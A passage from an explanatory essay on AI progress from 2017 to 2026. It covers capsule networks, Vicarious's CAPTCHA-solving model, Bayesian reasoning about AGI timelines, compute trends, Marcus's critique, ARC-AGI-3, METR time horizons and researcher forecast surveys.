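Each lower capsule $i$ represents a part, and each higher capsule $j$ represents a possible whole. For each pair, the network multiplies the lower capsule's vector by a learned matrix to get $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}$, a prediction about the higher capsule. Tilting a 7 does not change the position of its bar relative to the rest of the digit, so a matrix learned from upright digits should still work for tilted ones.

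The network then has to decide which whole each part belongs to. Sabour and colleagues called their procedure routing by agreement:

1. Set a score $b_{ij}$ for every pair of lower and higher capsules to zero.
2. Convert each lower capsule's scores into shares $c_{ij}$ that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher scores.
3. Add up the predictions for each higher capsule, weighted by the shares, and squash the total to get $\mathbf{v}_j$.
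4. Increase $b_{ij}$ by the agreement between prediction and output, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$.
5. Go back to step 2. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds.

Suppose two strokes in an image could belong to either a 7 or a 4. Both strokes predict the same vector for the 7, (1, 0), but for the 4 one predicts (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). In the first round, each stroke divides its output equally between the two digits. The predictions for the 7 add up to a vector of length 1, which is squashed to 0.50, and those for the 4 cancel out. Because the strokes agree on the 7, its share of each stroke's output rises from 50 percent to 62 and then 75 percent over the next two rounds. The 7's own output grows from 0.50 to 0.61 and then 0.69, while the 4's stays at zero.

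### How capsules performed

The network that Sabour and colleagues built for MNIST had 1,152 lower capsules and ten higher ones, one for each digit. During training, a small additional network redrew the image from the correct digit's capsule alone, which encouraged the capsule to record how that digit was written. When the researchers changed one number in the capsule's vector, the redrawn digit changed in width, stroke thickness or, for a 6, the size of its loop.

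The table gives error rates. To test overlapping digits, Sabour and colleagues laid one digit over a different one, and the network had to name both. The boxes around the two digits overlapped by 80 percent on average.

| Network | Routing rounds | Redrawing in training | MNIST | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | none | no | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| Capsule | 1 | no | 0.34% | not reported |
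| Capsule | 1 | yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| Capsule | 3 | no | 0.35% | not reported |
| Capsule | 3 | yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

On ordinary digits, the table gives only weak support for routing. Three rounds did no better than one without redrawing, and lowered the error rate by 0.04 points with it, or four images out of 10,000. The results on overlapping digits are much better evidence. The capsule network was only slightly ahead of the convolutional network after one round, and most of the gain came with three. It also had fewer than half as many adjustable numbers as the convolutional network.

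Sabour and colleagues also tested the claim that capsules cope better with unfamiliar viewpoints. They trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on digits that had been shifted but not rotated or stretched, and stopped when both were about 99.2 percent accurate. They then tested both on affNIST, a version of MNIST with small random distortions such as rotation and stretching. The capsule network got 79 percent right and the convolutional network 66 percent. This supports the claim, though the capsule network still got about a fifth of the slightly distorted digits wrong.

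Photographs were harder for capsule networks. On CIFAR-10, seven of them together had an error rate of 10.6 percent, which Sabour and colleagues said was about what convolutional networks had achieved when first tried on that data. They attributed this to the backgrounds, since a capsule network does best when it can account for everything in an image, and the clutter in CIFAR-10 was too varied for a network of reasonable size to model. Capsules can also represent only one instance of each kind of thing at each location, so the overlapping pairs never included two copies of the same digit.

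Sabour and colleagues made modest claims for capsules, which they compared with the recurrent networks that speech researchers were studying around 2000. They considered capsules promising but thought the approach would probably need "a lot more small insights" before it could beat a highly developed technology.

Some of the insights came, but capsules did not displace convolutional networks. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) describes a second design, matrix capsules, as a promising way to use fewer adjustable numbers and get better results on harder images. Researchers were still working on the idea in 2024, when *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* pointed out that the routing loop runs both in training and whenever the network is used. This increases the computation needed for each image. The extra computation and the trouble with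 cluttered photographs probably explain much of why the method stayed marginal. Most practical uses of image recognition involve such photographs, which convolutional networks already handled well.

### Vicarious's recursive cortical network

Vicarious had a similar complaint about pooling. If each piece of an outline can shift a little independently of its neighbours, the pieces may no longer form a recognisable shape. To address this, the company developed the recursive cortical network, which Dileep George and colleagues described in the 2017 *Science* paper *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Despite its name, it is a probabilistic graphical model. Its variables stand for things like "there is an edge here" or "this is a letter A", and the links between them show which variables affect which others. The program searches for the combination of values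 that best explains the image.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, set out the structure in detail and traced each part of it to a feature of the brain's visual cortex:

- Contours and surfaces have separate models. One represents outlines, and the other represents the colour and texture between them. People recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one, which suggests that they too treat shape separately from appearance.
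- The contour model is a hierarchy in which small pieces combine into larger ones and eventually into whole objects, such as letters.
- Sideways links between neighbouring pieces keep an outline continuous. Each piece can still move, so the model tolerates distortion, but the pieces have to move together.
- Information passes down the hierarchy as well as up. A few strokes may look like an "m" on their own, while the rest of the image makes "un" the better reading. The model can then drop the "m", because the "u" and the "n" have already accounted for its strokes.

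No known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find even roughly the best explanation in such a model. George and colleagues used message passing, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly update one another, and found that an order of updates modelled on activity in the visual cortex worked well in practice.

The same model could recognise a character, separate it from its background, infer any hidden parts, or draw new versions of it. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) contrasted this with GANs. A GAN can learn to produce faces, but nothing in the method lets it answer questions about a face it is shown.

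### Solve rates and training data

Vicarious reported that a single recursive cortical network read 66.6 percent of reCAPTCHA images correctly, 64.4 percent of BotDetect's, 57.4 percent of Yahoo's and 57.1 percent of PayPal's. It reached up to 90 percent when tuned to a single style. Security researchers regard a CAPTCHA as ineffective once a program can solve it 1 percent of the time. People scored 87.4 percent on reCAPTCHA, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017). These rates are for whole strings, so one wrong character counts as a failure.

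Other programs had solved text CAPTCHAs before, but George told WGBH that they had exploited weaknesses in one particular kind, which a site could fix with slight changes. Vicarious stressed how little training data its model needed. For reCAPTCHA, the model trained on five clean examples of each character, according to a press report that GI-Radar reproduced. The neural network that Vicarious used for comparison was more accurate, at 89.9 percent, but it had trained on 2.3 million images. Its accuracy dropped severely when the letters were slightly further apart, while the recursive cortical network coped with the wider spacing.

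Reports of this advantage differ widely. The abstract of the *Science* paper claims 300-fold data efficiency, but for reading text in photographs. For CAPTCHAs, Science Friday's *Could This AI Mean the Death of CAPTCHA* gave a factor of about 5,000, and the report in GI-Radar gave 50,000. The figure depends on whether a training example is a clean letter or a distorted string of letters. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) points out this difference between Vicarious's model and competing convolutional networks.

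A year later, another group tested the comparison with deep learning more rigorously. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used Vicarious's own reCAPTCHA collection, with 500 labelled images for training and 5,000 for testing. Trained on only those 500 images, a convolutional network was 10 percent more accurate than the recursive cortical network. A deeper version, also trained on altered copies of the images, exceeded the estimated human accuracy.

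This result seriously weakens the claim that deep learning needs millions of examples for the task, since a better-designed network succeeded with 500. But the convolutional network learned from labelled examples of the style it would face in the test, whereas Vicarious's model learned from clean letters and then had to cope with distortion. Better scores on ordinary reCAPTCHAs are also little evidence of how the network would perform when the spacing changes. Vicarious's stronger claim was about handling unfamiliar variations, and this evidence weakens that claim less than the one about the number of examples.

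George and colleagues explained the efficiency as a trade-off. The more assumptions are built into a learning system, the less data it needs, but the fewer problems it suits. Their model was built on the assumption that objects have smooth outlines enclosing fairly uniform surfaces, which fits letters and many everyday objects. People seem to have a similar bias, since they find QR codes hard to remember, while a convolutional network can learn to classify QR codes and even patterns of pure noise. George and colleagues hoped that a small set of such assumptions would be enough for general intelligence. The CAPTCHA results showed only that one set worked for letters, and Vicarious said it was still far from recognising the letter A with human flexibility.

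Alphabet, Google's parent company, acquired Vicarious in 2022 and merged it into Intrinsic, its robotics software business. AI models can now solve many picture-based CAPTCHAs too. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) found that the general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash solved 57 and 60 percent of a mixed set of puzzles, respectively.

### Comparing the three

The GAN portraits were the clearest advance, because anyone could see the improvement by comparing them with earlier ones. They showed that a network could generate one kind of image much better than before, but they were not evidence that it understood what faces are for or could do anything with them besides generate them.

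Capsule networks were an ambitious idea with limited evidence, and in 2017 the main claim about them was more untested than refuted. If Sabour and colleagues were right about viewpoints, capsules should have helped most with varied objects in real scenes. Their best results came from handwritten digits, and on small photographs they only matched the early convolutional networks.

The recursive cortical network addressed a weakness that Hassabis and others saw in the AI of the time, which needed far more experience than a person to learn. It did so in only one domain, using assumptions people had chosen to suit that domain. The 2018 comparison showed that ordinary deep learning could close part of the gap without those assumptions.

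None of the three became the main method in its area. Someone who saw the portraits in 2017 and expected generated images to keep improving would have been right, but would probably have been wrong about which technique would improve them.

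## Does fast progress show that AGI is near?

Anyone who looked at the board games and the portraits in 2018 and concluded that AGI was close needed more than the results themselves. Written out in full, the argument from pace goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are improving quickly.
2. They are improving at the things an AGI would need.
3. Few of those things are still missing.
4. The pace will last until the rest are in place.
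5. Therefore AGI is near.

The conclusion follows if everything above it is true, but the results of 2017–2018 are mostly evidence for the first premise.

### How much a surprising result should count

A result can be evidence for nearby AGI without proving it, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Let $N$ mean that AGI arrives within 20 years, $F$ that it does not, and $E$ that the results of 2017–2018 occur. Then

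$$P(N\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid N)\,P(N)}{P(E\mid N)\,P(N)+P(E\mid F)\,P(F)}$$

$P(N)$ is the "prior", the probability a person gave to nearby AGI before seeing the results. Suppose it is 20 percent. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works.

| | $P(E\mid N)$ | $P(E\mid F)$ | Belief in nearby AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results were likely either way | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Results would be surprising if AGI were far off | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |

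The calculation is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48) in the first row and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) in the second. Both people started from the same prior and expected such results if AGI was near. They disagree only about how likely the results would be if AGI were still far away.

So people can agree that AlphaZero is amazing and still put different numbers in the middle column. Those who think fast chips, exact rules and millions of practice games were enough to produce it will choose a number near 0.6 or higher. The number will be near 0.2 for those who think a program could hardly master three games by one method unless the field had found something close to general learning.

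People can also easily count the same evidence several times. If three results each had a probability of 0.8 if AGI was near and 0.2 if it was far, someone who treated them as independent would go from 20 percent confidence that AGI was near to 94 percent. But AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used nearly the same method, so the second was much less surprising once the first had appeared, whether AGI was near or far.

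Public attention also distorts how people judge progress. Suppose ten famous challenges each have a 10 percent chance of being solved in a given year, even if AGI is far off. The chance that at least one is solved is about 65 percent. Newspapers then cover the one that was solved, and readers compare the result with their low expectations for that particular challenge.

### Impressive tasks that turn out to be easy

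Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a program can get around the need for it. The first impressive tasks that programs manage are therefore also an unusual sample, since they tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this adverse selection in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some people had expected that winning at chess would take real progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that, given how IBM built the machine, the main lesson was that chess did not need methods that generalise. But AlphaGo's techniques seemed to him fairly general, and DeepMind had applied them to Go, so he concluded that existing methods would go further than he had thought. In the terms of the example above,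 he gave Deep Blue a likelihood ratio near 1 and AlphaGo a higher one. He still said he did not know whether a computer Go champion means that AGI is ten years away.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a more basic objection, which he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that early success is no basis for predicting final success, because calling something a "first step" assumes that the remaining steps lead to the goal. Someone climbing a hill gets higher but will not reach the sky by continuing to climb.

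Dreyfus's objection to the inference is a good one, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. Some first steps do lead to the goal, and critics could have made the same objection to the Wright brothers' gliders. To go further, a sceptic has to name something that current methods cannot achieve, and an optimist has to give a reason to think progress will continue towards AGI.

### The trends people could see in 2017

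In November 2017 a group led from Stanford released the first AI Index, an annual collection of statistics meant to replace impressions of AI progress with measurements. Stanford News (2017) reported that the number of active AI start-ups had grown 14-fold since 2000 and venture capital investment sixfold. AI publishing had grown ninefold in 20 years. Image and speech recognition were approaching or had passed human performance.

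Most of these figures measure activity, though, and a field can attract more money and students without solving its hardest problems. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) also discussed how difficult it is to compare machines with people. Business Standard's opinion piece *Artificial intelligence still isn't a game changer* (2017) interpreted the same Index as evidence that researchers were not much closer to replicating human intelligence than they had been decades earlier. The Index could support both readings because it measured how fast the field was moving but not how much work remained.

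Earlier that year, Sarah Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, examined data from each field to see whether deep learning had sped up progress. She found a clear jump in image and speech recognition when deep learning arrived. In chess and Go, she found that Elo ratings grew roughly steadily, but that sustaining this growth required exponential growth in hardware. Progress was least impressive in language, where systems improved steadily on tests such as answering questions or recognising paraphrases, with no sign that deep learning beat the existing trend.

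Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then corrected herself because the same progress can look fast or slow depending on the scale used. If a system's error rate falls from 16 percent to 8, then 4, then 2, its accuracy rises by 8 points, then 4, then 2, which looks like a slowdown. But each step halves the number of mistakes, so a graph of the logarithm of the error is a straight line. In a follow-up, *More on Progress in Image Recognition* (2017), she plotted six benchmarks this way and found continued improvement on all of them except possibly MNIST.

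She concluded that nothing in the record showed deep learning heading for general AI in the near future. She had looked for measurements of how well systems generalise from one domain to another and found none. She agreed with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, that the field had mostly found general methods for building narrow systems. Progress on those methods need not mean much progress towards a general method for building general systems.

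This was a fair summary of the evidence in January 2017, but some of the trends soon changed. Giraffe, the deep-learning chess program that Constantin cited, played at about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s. AlphaZero beat Stockfish later in 2017. Constantin also speculated that deep learning might suit images and sound better than words and symbols, but language later became its most successful area.

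### How OpenAI measured the growth in computing

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, seemed to offer firmer evidence. It estimated the "compute", or number of arithmetic operations, used in well-known training runs. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. AlexNet, the image network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much. The line of best fit doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, whereas the power of chips had doubled every two years under the long-running trend known as Moore's law.

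OpenAI argued that it was worth preparing for systems "far outside today's capabilities", but acknowledged that past trends could not show how long the growth in compute would last. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, went further, arguing from the trend that near-term AGI was plausible. His inference depends on the growth continuing and on more compute supplying whatever AGI requires.

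The opposite interpretation is just as natural. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought. Growth that fast would also be hard to sustain. He noted that people in most fields treat rapidly rising research inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend far more to develop the same number of new drugs. *On AI and Compute* reports Ryan Carey's related point that the compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects, so most of the trend came from companies spending more.

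Garfinkel saw one way to use the data to argue that AGI is near. Someone could estimate how much compute the human brain's functions require, show that developers will have that much before the growth stops, and argue that having it would almost be enough to build AGI. He thought it very difficult to make all three parts convincing.

OpenAI's own list gives reason not to treat compute as the measure of a result's importance. In an appendix, OpenAI named recent results that had used very little compute and said they were not material to its analysis. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

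OpenAI's trend in training compute did not last. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have required training a system with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

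A larger data set later explained much of the discrepancy. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems, while OpenAI had fitted its line to 15. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies trained much larger systems. The compute used for these systems started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend and then doubled about every ten months. A single line drawn from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the giant ones of 2017 is steeper than either trend.

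Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such data, supports this account in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*. It found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero alone distorted the curve for the largest systems, because most of their compute went into simulating games. It put growth in training compute at four to five times a year up to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives five times a year for the leading language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Over nine years, OpenAI's tenfold annual growth multiplies compute by a billion, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about two million.

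Neither reading has held up well. OpenAI's growth rate was already too high when it was published. But compute still grew enormously, and companies have kept paying for that growth for longer than Garfinkel's pessimistic reading suggested. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger scale, so the added compute evidently helped. How much compute an AGI would need is still unknown.

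### The missing abilities, according to Marcus and Brooks

Other researchers focused less on the speed of progress than on what the systems lacked. The best-known list came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he described ten limits of deep learning and argued that researchers would have to combine it with other techniques to reach AGI. He also warned that overselling the technology could bring on another AI winter.

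Most of the ten stem from neural networks' difficulty with inputs unlike their training examples, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They handled even numbers they had never seen, such as 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), they answered 14 (1110), because the last digit had been 0 in every training example and they had never learned to produce a 1 there.

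A child would see the rule immediately. Marcus's networks could interpolate, filling gaps between the examples they were trained on, but they couldn't extrapolate to cases of a new kind. He thought the larger networks of 2018 still had this problem, and he had some evidence. In one study he cited, 16 programs had to answer questions about passages of text. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passages, the programs' average accuracy dropped from 75 percent to 36 percent.

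Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, was more concerned with observers' mistakes. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) describes one of them as inferring competence from performance. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. In 2017 a program could write the same caption without any of that knowledge. Observers who judged the program as they would judge a person therefore overestimated its abilities.

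Brooks also listed trust in exponential growth as an error, and OpenAI's compute trend soon became a good example. But he was not arguing that AGI would never come. His essay quoted Amara's law, that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Russ Roberts opened Econlib's interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by asking him to explain the law.

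The Frisbee example is dated, since a current model that captions the photograph can also answer the questions. But people still infer competence from performance. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, thought four of the seven errors were especially relevant to the AI enthusiasm of the mid-2020s, and he discussed this one first. A program that passes a bar exam, for example, may still lack skills that every human who passes it has.

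### Yudkowsky on how far away AGI feels

Yudkowsky had replied to this kind of caution before Marcus's paper appeared. He is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay two days before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo Zero. He argued that a researcher's feeling that AGI is far away is poor evidence that it is, though he didn't claim that AGI was near.

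He gives two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. People who predict that something will take 50 years often mean only that they don't see how to do it, and they would feel the same if the solution were two years away.

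Yudkowsky then discussed leading researchers' usual reasons for doubting that AGI was near. They didn't know how to build one with present tools, they knew how hard it was to get anything to work, and they saw every day how stupid the systems were. He replied that tools improve, and guessed that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He also argued that people at the frontier always find their work difficult, because their job is to work on hard problems.

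He also described a conference panel whose members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said no robot would put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then right 50 to 60 percent of the time, and this panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent.

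The second prediction probably held, but only barely. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues reported that several systems had passed 90 percent by 2019. Researchers who could barely predict progress on one test two years ahead had little basis for confidence about AGI decades ahead.

There are fair objections to this argument. Yudkowsky chose the cases of Wright and Fermi because the experts were wrong, and he admitted that people had also said AGI was "fifty years" away sixty years earlier, when they were right. One reader who expected AGI later than he did replied that a secret breakthrough was possible, but that the argument was not probabilistic enough. If nobody outside a laboratory can see signs of AGI, that is still weak evidence that the laboratory doesn't have it.

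Another reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster who always says "20 more" is reasoning correctly but will be badly wrong at the end. If breakthroughs arrive like that, neither a long wait nor a recent success makes the next one more likely. This weakens the argument that fast progress means AGI is near as much as it weakens confident claims that AGI is far away. Yudkowsky accepted this, and knew of no sign, short of AGI itself, that reliably meant it was two, five or ten years away.

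### Marcus's ten limits in 2026

Marcus put "thus far" into the headings of most of his limits, so it is reasonable to ask how they have held up.

1. Deep learning needs a great deal of data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between 10 and 21 can use the word at once, and Marcus wrote that deep learning could not learn from definitions in this way. By 2020 it could. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them in sensible sentences. Training a language model still takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.
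2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. One Atari program that had mastered the game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. General-purpose models now write proofs, solve CAPTCHAs and program computers, so the limit is out of date as a claim about range. KataGo's blindness to large rings suggests that a program can still have superhuman results and a shallow grasp of what it is doing.
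3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as a clause inside another clause. Language models still process text as a sequence of word fragments. But they can write long programs and Lean proofs, in which one badly nested step causes the whole thing to fail. The missing structure has mattered much less than Marcus expected.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference. Marcus's example was the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". Current models handle such sentences with ease, and the Winograd result was an early sign of this.
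5. It is opaque. This limit largely stands. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a network, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer.
6. It does not combine well with prior knowledge. If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, is the hole in the carrot or the pin? As far as Marcus knew, nobody had even tried such questions with deep learning. Models now answer them from what they have absorbed from text. It is still hard to give a network one particular law and be certain that it will obey it, which is why AlphaProof relies on a separate program to check its proofs.
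7. It cannot inherently tell causes from correlations. Children's vocabulary grows as they get taller, though height doesn't teach them words. A language model can explain this, but so can many of the texts it trained on. Whether such models can work out causes that nobody has described is harder to test and remains open.
8. It assumes a stable world. Google Flu Trends predicted flu from searches and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Developers now let models look things up, which helps with recent facts. But an ordinary model's weights do not change while people use it, and Hassabis still described continuous learning as unsolved in January 2026.
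9. Its answers cannot be fully trusted. In 2017 researchers made an image network take a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. New attacks beat KataGo even after its developers had trained it against earlier ones, and two strong general-purpose models failed about 40 percent of the puzzles in a 2026 CAPTCHA test. This limit stands.
10. It is hard to engineer with. A system may work in the conditions its developers tried and fail in others, and they cannot offer the kind of guarantee that an aircraft designer can. Brooks later made a similar point about a "long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix". This one stands too, except where an exact checker such as Lean can reject the errors.

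Deep learning has at least partly overcome most of the limits on what it could do, but the limits on its reliability and control remain. This record counts against reading the 2018 list as evidence that AGI was decades away, and it gives Yudkowsky's warning some support. It doesn't show that Marcus was wrong about AGI, because an AGI that nobody can trust with an unfamiliar job would be a poor substitute for a person.

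There is also some dispute about why models got past the limits. Large models may have learned to extrapolate. Or their training data may have grown until most of the test questions lay between examples they had already seen, in which case the weakness from 1997 is still there but harder to find. A test can distinguish between these explanations only if its problems are new to the system being tested.

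### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, addressed this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by distinguishing a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it learns new skills. Developers can increase that skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess, so its playing strength is little evidence of how quickly it could learn something else. Chollet considers one system more intelligent than another if it gets further on unfamiliar tasks with the same experience and starting knowledge.

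His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and its output, and the solver has to find the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much.

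Language models did poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI test for years, but leading models now solve about 98 percent of it. A harder version followed in 2025. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with small interactive worlds that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

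The September score depended on the model's "harness", the software that passes it the screen, returns its moves and manages what it remembers. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 percent with another harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Whether a system that needs the right software around it has acquired the skill "itself" depends on whether "system" means the model or the whole product.

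These scores, which rose from 0.5 percent in about six months, refute the sceptical claim that such systems cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar small world. But the worlds are still small, and the goals can be reached in a short session. Developers also work towards any famous test, which makes it less clear that a high score reflects learning on the spot. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. Chollet has suggested a stricter test, under which AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

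### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, chose a measure closer to ordinary work. It has skilled people carry out tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete a task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so METR calls $h$ the model's 50 percent time horizon.

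METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including METR's, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence of fast progress is even stronger now than it was in 2018.

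But a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the 16-hour tasks. If $\beta$ were 1, a value chosen here for simplicity, it would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer who needs near-certain results would care more about the ten-minute figure than the 16-hour one. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, unlike much of a manager's or a nurse's work.

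In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

Going from 16 hours to 2,000, about a year of full-time work, would take seven doublings, or roughly 20 months at the recent rate and four years at the older one. Either would be remarkable, but both estimates assume that the trend continues well beyond what METR can measure. A system that completed half of a set of year-long, mostly software tasks would be AGI only if it could also do, or learn to do, the rest of what people do.

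## What researchers forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

In May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team led by Katja Grace wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied, or 21 percent. The survey is the best evidence of what researchers expected just before the results of 2017–2018.

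The team asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is harder to reach than AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than people. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10 percent chance of arriving within nine years.

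About two-thirds of the respondents said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Half had been in the field for six years or less, so many were comparing two short periods. Still, their answers show that researchers could believe progress was speeding up and also expect HLMI to take decades. The answers were confidential, so respondents had little reason to adjust them for an audience.

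Other surveys gave similar or somewhat earlier dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. To qualify in that survey, a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and the median date for a 50% chance of such a machine was between 2040 and 2050.

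AlphaZero and the AI-generated portraits seem to have changed researchers' forecasts little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in late 2019, whose combined forecast gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

### Every task, or every occupation

Grace and colleagues worded the question differently for some respondents, asking when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. With this wording, the date for even odds was 2138, 122 years away.

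These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. A consistent forecaster could not put the date for occupations after the date for tasks, let alone 77 years after it. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups probably don't explain the gap.

The answers about single jobs have the same problem. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, but thought it would take 109 years to automate an AI researcher's job. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. Both groups expected machines to take over surgery decades before AI research.

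Nobody has fully explained the gap. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, like a benchmark, while "occupation" makes them think of colleagues, customers and responsibility. People may also confuse what machines could do with what employers would let them do, although AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore cases like jury service where being human is part of the qualification.

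The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. The team asked some people for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for its probability in a given year. In the team's statistical model, people who named years predicted waits about 29 percent shorter than those who gave probabilities.

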